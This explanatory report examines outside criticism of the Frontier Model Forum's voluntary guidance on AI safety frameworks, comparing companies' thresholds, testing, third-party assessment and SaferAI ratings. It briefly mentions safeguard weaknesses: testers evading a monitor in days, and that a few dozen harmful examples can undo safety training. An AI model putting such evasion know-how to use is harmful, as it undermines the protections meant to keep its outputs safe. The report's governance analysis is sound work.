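# Outside criticism of the Frontier Model Forum's work on AI safety frameworks

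## The Forum's workstream and the case for voluntary guidance

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a US non-profit body that six large AI companies fund and oversee. It works on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. One of its programmes publishes voluntary guidance on safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from such models. Critics outside the industry object that the guidance is vague, non-binding and written by the companies it covers. Much of the criticism, though, targets the frameworks that particular companies have published, or the idea of an industry regulating itself, rather than the guidance itself.

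### Members, board and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum deliberately limits who can join. Its *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, to disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating their risks, and to run safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release. The company must also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

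Membership appears not to have changed in 2026. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six firms in June testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to the end of July 2026, includes no announcement of a new member after Amazon and Meta. Three of the six are planning a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

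Each member has one seat on the board. Going by the job titles in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, four of the six directors work in policy or external affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director of global AI and machine learning at Amazon's cloud business. No director has a title in safety research or model testing. This is a little awkward for a body that claims authority based on technical knowledge, although a board can oversee technical guidance without drafting it.

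The founders also planned a more independent advisory board. In the Forum's launch text, *Our purpose*, they said they would set it up "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds. The Forum's *Our mission*, written after Meserole had become executive director, still described the board as a future plan, but added that its members would include people from academia and civil society. The annual report lists the operating board but no advisory board.

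Member fees fund the Forum. It reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, and programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of its spending in those years. The Forum is small compared with the companies it advises, and safety frameworks are only one of its four workstreams. The others cover biological risk, cyber risk and the security of AI systems. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it.

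### How safety frameworks became the standard instrument

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The core of a safety framework is a company's promise, made in advance, that if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, specified protections will be in place before work or release goes ahead. One attraction of the format is that people who disagree about how dangerous today's models are can still agree on what would count as dangerous and what should happen then.

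The promise became an industry norm at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, define risk thresholds with input from trusted outsiders (including their home governments, "as appropriate"), keep risks below those thresholds, and explain what part, if any, external actors play in checking their adherence.

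Several companies published frameworks shortly before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an update from Google DeepMind. By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 published frameworks. That December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 20 signatories and the same 12 frameworks. By then lawmakers had also adopted the format in California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

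The Forum's workstream developed alongside this. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, the workstream's purpose is to refine the concept, establish best practices and guide implementation. It publishes issue briefs, which are short statements of preliminary consensus among member firms, and longer technical reports on how firms carry out each part of a framework. Four technical reports appeared in 2025, on testing for dangerous capabilities, thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment. A fifth, on cyber risks, followed in February 2026.

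### The five components, and one model's passage through them

The founding document of the series is a brief from November 2024, the Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum drew it from the Seoul commitments, its members' existing frameworks and expert input, and matched each component to one or more of the commitments. There are five:

1. Risk identification: the company works out which severe threats its future models could create, starting with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
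2. Thresholds: it defines, with reasons, the level of capability or risk at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and the level at which the risk would be unacceptable without them.
3. Assessment: it describes how and when it will test whether a model has reached a threshold, for example before release, or each time relevant capabilities grow by some multiple.
4. Mitigation: it sets out the safeguards that go with each threshold, and commits to action such as restricting development and release if effective ones do not yet exist.
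5. Governance: it explains who checks that the company follows its own framework, what part outsiders play and how the document can change.

Suppose a company is about to train a new model. Its biologists start by describing a threat in which someone with basic scientific training wants to grow a known pathogen but keeps failing, because written protocols leave out the troubleshooting that people learn in the lab. A model that could supply that troubleshooting would remove the obstacle.

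Next, the company borrows a threshold from OpenAI. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This is a capability threshold, which uses what the model can do as a proxy for danger. A risk threshold would limit the harm itself, for example by setting a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills more than some number of people. In the brief, the Forum called capability thresholds current best practice but left room for risk thresholds.

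Testing starts partway through training. The company might use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with photographs and micrographs. The research group SecureBio built it with money from the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme the Forum now manages. The half-trained model does badly, but the finished one does about as well as a specialist, so the company pays for a slower and more expensive trial. One group of novices attempts a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and another attempts it without. Five in 40 succeed without the model and 18 in 40 with it. The company decides that this is "meaningful" help and treats the threshold as crossed.

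The company must now have safeguards in place before release. It tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any protections. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a monitor that screens conversations. Hired testers get past the monitor in two days, so the company delays the release. The testers fail to get past the second version, an internal committee signs off, and the company publishes an account of the evidence. The framework's governance section identifies who sits on that committee and whether anyone outside the company saw the results. It should also specify what approvals the company needs to move the threshold instead of holding back the model.

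Most of the key decisions in this story depend on the company's own judgement about which threat to worry about, how much help is meaningful, and how hard the testers should try. Under the brief, the company should disclose much of its reasoning, but the brief gives no figure for any of these judgements.

### The argument for doing it this way

In its 2024 brief, the Forum called safety frameworks "a relatively nascent concept" and saw a clear need for research, norms and guidance. When it introduced the technical reports five months later, it said developers agreed on the high-level structure of a framework but showed "significant variation" in how they implemented it. It argued that harmonising the practice would set clear expectations of what counts as adequate and allow "meaningful comparisons" between companies' assurances. Most important, in its view, harmonisation would turn general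 principles into consistent practices that people could evaluate and improve.

The frameworks themselves provide good evidence for this argument. OpenAI's thresholds use "novice" for someone with a basic technical background, while Microsoft's use "medium-skilled actor" for a person with a science or engineering education. Both companies treat the ability to give such a person meaningful help with a known biological weapon as a "High" level of capability, but a reader has to compare the definitions to find that out. Two companies could as easily use the same word for different dangers. Until the terms match, an outsider can't tell whether one firm's limit is stricter than another's.

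METR's comparison also roughly shows how far a shared structure has spread. METR checked the 12 frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Five of the Forum's six members had all nine, and Amazon lacked only the conditions for halting development. Among the six companies outside the Forum, only G42 had all nine. The guidance shouldn't get much of the credit for this, since the Forum based its brief partly on its members' existing frameworks. A framework can also include an element but treat it weakly. Still, the members seem to have converged on a common outline, which is roughly what the Forum set out to encourage.

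The Forum's other main argument is that it can draw on its members' expertise. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement of July 2023, the four founders said the body would use their "technical and operational expertise" to benefit the wider field. The workstream says that relying heavily on member firms and external experts keeps it "grounded in practical experience". Meserole told Congress that he joined because more powerful models would require "trusted and credible channels" for passing information from industry to the public. The companies train the models, see how people try to misuse them and learn first which safeguards fail. Since March 2025 the members have also had an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A standards writer with no access to any of this would lack some of the relevant facts. That is a strong reason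 to involve the firms in writing standards, but a much weaker reason to let them decide the final text.

A third argument often made for voluntary guidance is that rules written too early could fix the wrong methods in place. The Forum does not make this argument in either the 2024 brief or Meserole's testimony. The brief makes the milder points that "other approaches may emerge" which also satisfy the Seoul commitments, and that thresholds are still an area of active research. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch", but he was talking about channels for sharing security information, and he had said at the outset that he would not advocate particular policies. Among the members, Microsoft comes closest to the argument when it defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework on the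 ground that they give flexibility while understanding of the risks is still evolving.

The worry has some substance, as the 2024 brief shows. In it, the Forum named two areas of risk, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and said there was no broad consensus yet on others, such as increasingly autonomous systems. A year later, METR listed automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of further models, among the three most common threats in company frameworks. A law that had copied the Forum's list in 2024 would have missed it. But METR had already found autonomous capabilities of this sort in the company policies it studied in August 2024, three months before the brief came out. The consensus text was therefore narrower than what some leading developers had already put in writing, which is a drawback of guidance that waits for every member to agree.

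Independent support for industry-led safety work comes mainly from evidence about older industries. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. They chose these sectors because human safety is paramount in both and industry consortia have been key to improving it. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI by applying firms' expertise and resources to emerging risks without overburdening the firms. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia, and they name the Forum as an example.

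How much this helps the Forum depends on how similar the cases are. Simpson and colleagues chose sectors where industry bodies had succeeded, so their study is good evidence that such bodies can improve safety but little evidence of how often they do. Airlines and nuclear operators also work under regulators that can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, so voluntary bodies in those industries supplement compulsory rules. Simpson and colleagues evidently see a role for the state too, since they address two further recommendations to national regulators. Their study dates from January 2025, three months before the first technical report, so it offers little evidence about the Forum's more detailed guidance.

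RAND, the US research institute, also takes industry-led arrangements seriously. Its researchers described four workable models for governing the narrower problem of AI security. In one, an industry consortium certifies the firms that comply. In another, firms regulate themselves with closer help from government on standards, intelligence and technical expertise. The Forum more closely resembles the self-regulation model, because its mandates are to identify best practices, advance research and share information, not to certify that companies have met a standard.

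## The charge that the guidance is vague and written by the firms it covers

Both charges date from the Forum's launch in July 2023. *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, Harrison Dupré's article for the news site Futurism, described what future members would have to promise as a "general and mostly unspecified commitment" to safety and responsibility. It also stressed that the founders were "all for-profit companies with a financial incentive to churn out AI products". Harrison Dupré called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules, but granted that it was a start. The article was criticizing the Forum itself, which had not yet published any guidance. Its first brief on the components of safety frameworks came 16 months later.

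More recent critics have made similar complaints about the industry as a whole. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says that AI has "no common measuring stick". It contrasts nuclear facilities, which must have the safeguards required for their hazard category, with AI, where a handful of developers write their own standards with almost no oversight. It also says that companies too often put their profits ahead of public safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in regulation, including the definition of acceptable risks and the independent verification of safety claims.

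Criticism that names the workstream's own documents seems to be much scarcer. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) offered governments, academics and civil society a way to judge companies' frameworks, but it came out two months before the Forum's brief. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) cites a Forum publication, but only as a source on what frameworks do. The reading of the brief that follows is therefore this report's own.

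### What an auditor could check in the 2024 brief

The phrase "as appropriate" appears six times in the body of the Frontier Model Forum's November 2024 brief. Two uses are harmless, because one leaves room for other ways of defining a risk threshold and one describes future briefs. The other four qualify things a company should do: disclose how outsiders contributed to its thresholds, publish information about its risk assessments, describe who oversees the framework, and update the framework.

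The same parts of the brief contain other qualifiers. On publishing assessments, firms "should also consider committing to sharing" information "as appropriate", so a firm could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it. On internal compliance, a framework "may" list the firm's commitments "to the extent feasible". The brief is much stricter about what a company works out for itself than about what it shows to other people. It states without qualification that a framework should define clear thresholds, give reasons for them and describe how the company will test for them.

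Some of this language came from governments. But in the Seoul commitments, "as appropriate" seems to apply only to input from home governments on thresholds, and the firm still has to seek input from somebody. In the brief, it applies to disclosing any outside input. The Forum had a good reason to leave some discretion, because published test details can help attackers or contaminate later tests. That justifies keeping test questions secret, but hardly justifies withholding whether anyone outside the company oversees the framework.

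The brief's summary table and body text also give different versions of its most important commitment, which is what a company does when its safeguards aren't good enough.

| | Summary table | Body text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risks after safeguards "remain too high" | The model is above a pre-stated threshold and the firm lacks effective safeguards |
| Action | "pause development or deployment to the public" | "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" |
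| End point | None | "until effective safeguards have been developed" |

An auditor using the table's wording could check training logs and release dates to see whether the company had stopped. But "too high" has no fixed meaning, so the company could deny that it ever had a duty to stop. The body text is better on this point because the company has stated its threshold in advance and the auditor can compare the test results with it, although "effective" still leaves room for argument.

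The body text is much weaker on the action. Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose model crossed a biological threshold and whose first monitor failed within two days, had kept its release date and simply limited each user to a few biology questions a day. That would have broken a promise to pause, but under the body text the company could argue that it had restricted deployment and that this was appropriate. The auditor could confirm that the limit existed, but could call it inadequate only by replacing the company's judgement with their own. A commitment that combined the body text's trigger with the table's action would be fairly easy to check, but the brief never puts the two in the same sentence.

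Even the table's version has a gap, because its "or" allows a company to promise only to hold back a release while it continues to train the model. Amazon's framework, for example, had no conditions for halting development when METR made its comparison.

A company can follow the brief and still write a precise framework. The brief is advice on what to write, and an auditor would check a company against the framework it published, which may be far stricter. The brief's loose wording matters mainly because it determines how little a company can promise while still following the guidance.

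### What the later publications pinned down

The Forum described the 2024 brief as preliminary and promised more depth, so its later work is the fairest test of the vagueness charge. It published a taxonomy of safety evaluations in December 2024, then turned to thresholds. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, compared four ways of setting a threshold. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so a limit on it works at best as a first filter. A risk threshold is the most direct. Aviation regulators, for instance, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have data on past failures that AI developers lack. Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute and risk thresholds. Outcome-based thresholds start from an intolerable harm and depend on whether the model would uniquely enable someone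 to cause it. The Forum set no level for any of the four and left open how a company should decide that a model has crossed one.

The aviation comparison is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants a numerical limit on risk today, but a weaker one to the 2026 US proposal for a hazard scale modelled partly on biosafety levels. Such a scale sorts dangers into tiers and doesn't need a failure rate. Microsoft already grades cyber capabilities from low to critical, so lack of agreement seems to be a bigger obstacle to a shared scale than lack of data.

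The Frontier Model Forum went further in its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds. The report put the rough scale of economic harm at tens of billions of dollars, while noting that developers have no standard definition. It added advanced autonomous behaviour, which the 2024 brief had not included, to the domains where consensus was emerging. It also separated the question of whether a model is capable enough to need safeguards from the question of whether the safeguards are good enough for training or release to continue.

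The biggest question it left open was which baseline a company should use to measure how much danger its model adds. A fixed baseline is the world as it was on one date, while a moving baseline is whatever tools exist now, including rival models. The Forum warned that a moving baseline can produce "risk creep", where each new model adds too little risk to cross a threshold but the small increases accumulate. Its members had not settled on one approach. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible compared with existing tools and other frontier models. The same model could therefore count as dangerous at Anthropic but not at Meta if a competitor had recently released something similar.

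The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is much more concrete about testing than the 2024 brief. A company can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model it considers safe, which takes days. It can test the model for a specific skill that experts think attackers need but lack, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help. The Forum explained the weaknesses of each method and reported that most developers keep their testing teams separate from the teams that build the models.

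The Forum's guidance left the choice of method to the company, stating that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". It described preregistration, in which testers write down their methods and scoring rules before they see any results, as something "some developers may also at times choose" to do. The Forum had a practical reason for caution, since testers often discover flaws in a new experiment only while running it. But preregistration is also one of the few ways an outsider could tell whether a company had changed its criteria after seeing the results.

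The report on safeguards, also from June 2025, follows a similar pattern. The Frontier Model Forum sorted safeguards into five types, from filtering training data to controlling who may use a model. It acknowledged that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training, and that people can restore supposedly deleted knowledge with modest effort. This helps auditors see which weaknesses to test. But the Forum did not tell companies which combination of safeguards to use, and noted that other "equally valid approaches exist".

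The Frontier Model Forum's most specific document is its February 2026 report on cyber risk. In it, the Forum printed its members' cyber thresholds side by side and identified two that most of them share in some form: a model that significantly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run a whole attack without human help. The wording still varies a lot. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that is fully patched and protected by multi-factor login, which a tester could check by building such a network and having the model attack it. Google's threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", and nearly every word of that needs further definition.

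The Forum conceded much of the critics' point. It acknowledged that "significant" is ambiguous, that developers must use their own judgement in applying it, and that this may make it hard to compare safety standards between companies. It suggested that agreement on the term "may be useful". Its list of the cyber benchmarks that members cite supports the concession. Of the nine benchmarks, seven are listed for only one member and the other two for three members each. Microsoft's only entry, SecBench, is listed for no other member, so the list contains no common test for comparing Microsoft with the others. The companies may run further tests in private, but that doesn't help outsiders. Fifteen months after the first brief, the Forum had made the differences between its members much easier to see but had done little to reduce them.

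### Outside checks, on the company's terms

Third-party assessment, in which an outsider checks a company's safety tests or claims, could make up for some of this. A good assessor can judge whether a company's reasoning is sound even where no shared standard exists. The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessment distinguished three uses: confirming the company's own tests, examining the model by independent methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks.

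According to the Forum, outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model is close to or past a capability threshold, or when the company relies on a new kind of safeguard. For a model far below the thresholds, a targeted check of the company's own work "may be sufficient". This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but it is partly circular, because the company's own tests usually show how close the model is to a threshold. If those tests understate what the model can do, the company will see little reason to call in an outsider when it most needs one. The Forum did not set a point at which a company must get an outside assessment.

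The company also chooses the assessor. The Forum wanted assessors to have independent judgement, relevant expertise and good security, and it listed accreditation and sustainable funding among the problems still to solve. It allowed a company's own staff to carry out open-ended assessments if they were "sufficiently independent" of the teams that did the original testing. Employees are an odd inclusion in guidance on third parties, though they may do excellent work and will often have better access than an outsider.

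The Forum called for "comprehensive results reporting" without specifying who should receive the results. It said assessors should honour confidentiality agreements and get "only the minimum information necessary", and it left protocols for sharing their findings to future work. A company that commissioned an assessment could keep highly critical findings private and still follow the guidance.

The report also concentrates on checking models and safeguards and leaves broader auditing aside. Checking whether a company has followed its own framework is a separate matter, and the Forum said in 2024 that future briefs might describe how third parties could do this. As of July 2026, the Forum's publications list has no brief or technical report devoted to governance. It also lacks the follow-up that the Forum planned in August 2025, which would match its terms for outside assessment to established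 standards in other industries. The later series has therefore done least for the part of the 2024 brief that most needed to be more precise.

### Whether the authors' interests show in the text

The Forum's usual explanation for leaving things open is that the science is young, which is a good explanation for some of the gaps. Nobody knows exactly how much help for a novice attacker should count as significant, and a falsely precise threshold could be worse than a vague term. But a company doesn't need new science to disclose which outsiders it consulted, who checks its compliance or whether an assessor disagreed with it. The conflict-of-interest charge is most persuasive about these disclosures, because a clear duty to make them would constrain the firms and they could meet it now.

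The Forum's position on a common baseline is harder to interpret. One of its objections to a fixed standard is that such a standard "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards". This is a competitive concern, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had provisions allowing them to reconsider some protections in light of what other developers did. The objection also has a safety rationale, since one company's restraint achieves less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to keep stronger safeguards than that rival. Still, the Forum brings the main competitors together, so it is unusually well placed to propose a baseline, but it only noted that harmonised practices would help.

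Other parts of the record count against the charge. The Forum published weaknesses in its members' safeguards and set their inconsistent thresholds side by side, which a body that existed only to flatter them would have had little reason to do. It also accepted that developers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and that the final answer requires "inclusive public discourse" and appropriate governance structures. This is close to the critics' own position, although the Forum did not propose a procedure for reaching that answer.

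Outsiders do have some input. For the capability report, the Forum drew on work by the UK and US governments' AI institutes, METR and RAND, among others, but the later cyber report was based on "expert discussions among FMF member firms". At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Forum hosted a panel on safety frameworks whose ten speakers included Chloe Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that grades those frameworks. The Forum deserves credit for inviting a critic to speak, but that is much less than giving critics a say in the text. It has sought outside views more formally in other work. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* opened a scheme for rating safeguard failures to public comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum is to review the responses in consultation with its members.

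The Forum does not appear to have answered either charge directly. Its publications list includes comments to government agencies and congressional testimony, but nothing titled as a reply to critics. In his annual letter, Meserole thanked experts in academia and civil society for their time and called the technical reports the "most comprehensive and in-depth resource to date" on putting frontier AI risk management into practice. He did not mention the objection that the firms wrote the guidance for themselves, though he may have addressed it in interviews or talks.

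## What outside ratings say about the companies' frameworks

None of the 12 companies with a published safety framework scores above 34% in the latest ratings from SaferAI, a French non-profit that had a speaker on the Forum's Paris panel. Anthropic scores highest and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, last revised March 2026), contains the ratings, which assess what each company wrote in its own framework, not the Forum's guidance.

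| Company | Forum member | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | No | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
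| Amazon | Yes | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | No | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | No | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | No | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | No | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| *Average, members* | | *24%* | *20%* | *21%* | *30%* | *26%* |
| *Average, non-members* | | *14%* | *13%* | *13%* | *12%* | *19%* |

Anthropic's row is out of date. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five newer versions, the latest from July 2026.

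### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI reads the framework and nothing else. It ignores research papers and the reports that companies publish alongside new models, and it doesn't try to find out what happens inside the company. It applies 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds possible dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
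- Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, and the checks that they still work.
- Governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each criterion comes with a checklist and a score from 0% (the framework doesn't mention the subject) to 100% (exemplary). Saying the company "may" do something scores lower than saying it "will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with any relevant quotation and suggestions for improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

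The standard comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that these industries deal with very different things but have "very similar principles" for managing risk (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which describes SaferAI's original method, adds that those industries have refined the principles over decades. Stelling and colleagues argue that regulators and investors may expect AI companies to offer the same level of assurance.

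Stelling and colleagues accept that the benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural while the field is young. Their best evidence that companies could still do better is what they call the peer ceiling, which combines the highest score that any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion. It is 51%, so a company could score almost three times the median of 18% just by copying what its peers have already written.

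The ceiling also helps to separate gaps that companies could close now from gaps that need new methods. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good examples exist that most companies haven't followed. In risk analysis, the ceiling is 28% and the median is 17%, which suggests that nobody has worked out how to do it well. The Forum's guidance has the same two kinds of gap. The ceiling may slightly overstate the industry's progress, though, because a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily make ambitious promises.

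### From Amazon's text to a number

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has put numbers on its capability thresholds. In Amazon's framework, a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The cyber threshold also uses the phrase "material uplift". Amazon says controlled trials can measure uplift, citing one of the Forum's issue briefs.

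SaferAI gave Amazon some credit for choosing something measurable, but most of the marks were for saying how much uplift counts as material, which Amazon doesn't do. A reader of Amazon's framework couldn't tell whether the novice trial result described earlier would cross the threshold. Amazon scored 25%, the grade for addressing a criterion partially and with limited information. No company scored higher on this criterion, and Meta scored 0%.

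The score then passes through several layers of weights. This criterion makes up 45% of the marks for risk indicators, which make up 30% of the marks for putting a risk limit into practice. Those make up 65% of risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total:

0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.022

Full marks would therefore add about 2.2 percentage points to the overall score, and Amazon received roughly half a point. If Amazon named a convincing figure, its overall score would rise from 18% to about 20%. That is a small increase for what could be the most useful change to the document, so the scores on individual criteria are often more informative than the total.

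### Earlier rounds, and why they are hard to compare

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, when it was funded mainly by the non-profit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It gave six companies scores out of 5, with "strong" requiring more than 4. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak", and it gave xAI 0. Campos told Chow that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management and that he hoped its score would be temporary. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed the ratings and said the companies can't be allowed to grade their own work.

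In July 2025, TIME reported new scores of 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. None rated above "weak". In Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Campos said that writing plans down had been a big step for many companies, but many were "still far from what experts consider to be adequate".

SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable because it changed its method. In 2024 it gave credit for anything a company had published, including research, but in 2025 it counted only the framework and used more detailed criteria. Anthropic's score fell nine points, from 44% (2.2 out of 5) to 35%, and Google DeepMind's fell too. SaferAI also marked Anthropic down for weakening a commitment on insider threats days before releasing the Claude 4 models, which Campos called "very bad process". SaferAI hasn't published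 how much of Anthropic's fall came from the new method and how much from the weakened commitment, so the nine points don't measure a decline in the company's safety work. The rise in xAI's score, from 0 to 18%, is easier to explain because xAI published a framework between the two ratings.

The scores have changed little since July 2025. Anthropic and Meta have each dropped one percentage point, xAI has dropped two, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind haven't changed. One-point changes are meaningless, because the detailed results at the back of SaferAI's paper still list Anthropic at 35% and Meta at 22%. The main and detailed results differ more on some components. G42's governance score, for example, is 38% in the main results and 42% in the detailed ones.

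### Members compared with non-members

The six Forum members rated average 24%, against 14% for the six non-members. Every member scores higher than every non-member except G42, which beats all the members but Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so it was partly rating its own work. Without G42, the non-members average 12%.

The gap is widest in risk treatment, at about 18 points, compared with 7 or 8 in each of the other groups. Some of this probably reflects the kind of company that joins the Forum. Amazon scores highest for protecting models from theft, at 74%, because of nearly three pages on security infrastructure that draw heavily on its cloud business. It would presumably have had that expertise without the Forum. In governance, Google DeepMind and Meta score below the median for all 12 companies.

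Twelve companies are too few to separate the effect of membership from the effects of size, money and experience. They are also not a random sample, because eight of the 20 Seoul signatories that METR counted had published nothing to rate. The Forum's disclosure requirement for new members filters the group further. Anthropic, the top scorer, published its first framework 14 months before the Forum's brief on components. The four members other than Anthropic and OpenAI average 19%, only five points above the non-members. The comparison shows that members have written somewhat fuller frameworks, but it can't show whether the Forum contributed to the difference.

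SaferAI treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five leading developers, but companies outside that group got the best scores on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42 has a management committee dedicated to risk, Naver gives its board or a risk committee the final decision, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. To harmonise practice, the Forum could recommend that its members copy these measures, although a promise that works for a smaller developer might not work for a larger one.

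### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The indicators cover six areas, including safety frameworks. The reviewers see public documents and information the companies supply.

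Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta came fourth, so the four Forum members in the index took the top four places. Microsoft and Amazon weren't among the nine companies graded. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with scores of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33 out of 4. Membership doesn't seem to explain this ranking well either, because Meta was already a Forum member when it came sixth in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), behind xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

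The December 2025 reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for safety frameworks alone, and Meta and xAI a D+ each. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first in this area but still concluded that company frameworks "have weak teeth". This criticism concerns how much the commitments bind the companies that made them, and it applies to the industry, not to the Forum's guidance.

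The index and SaferAI's ratings agree partly because they share criteria and weights, so they are not two independent assessments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring table on the institute's website, has the same main criteria as SaferAI's and the same weights, such as 40% for classifying known risks and 20% for finding unknown ones.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative provides better corroboration. It compared company frameworks with international risk management standards without scoring them. It credited the frameworks with practical features designed for frontier AI, such as capability thresholds, but found that they often don't state explicitly what counts as a risk, why a threshold is set where it is, or how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm. These gaps are mostly in risk analysis, the category with the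 lowest top score in SaferAI's ratings.

### What a good score can hide

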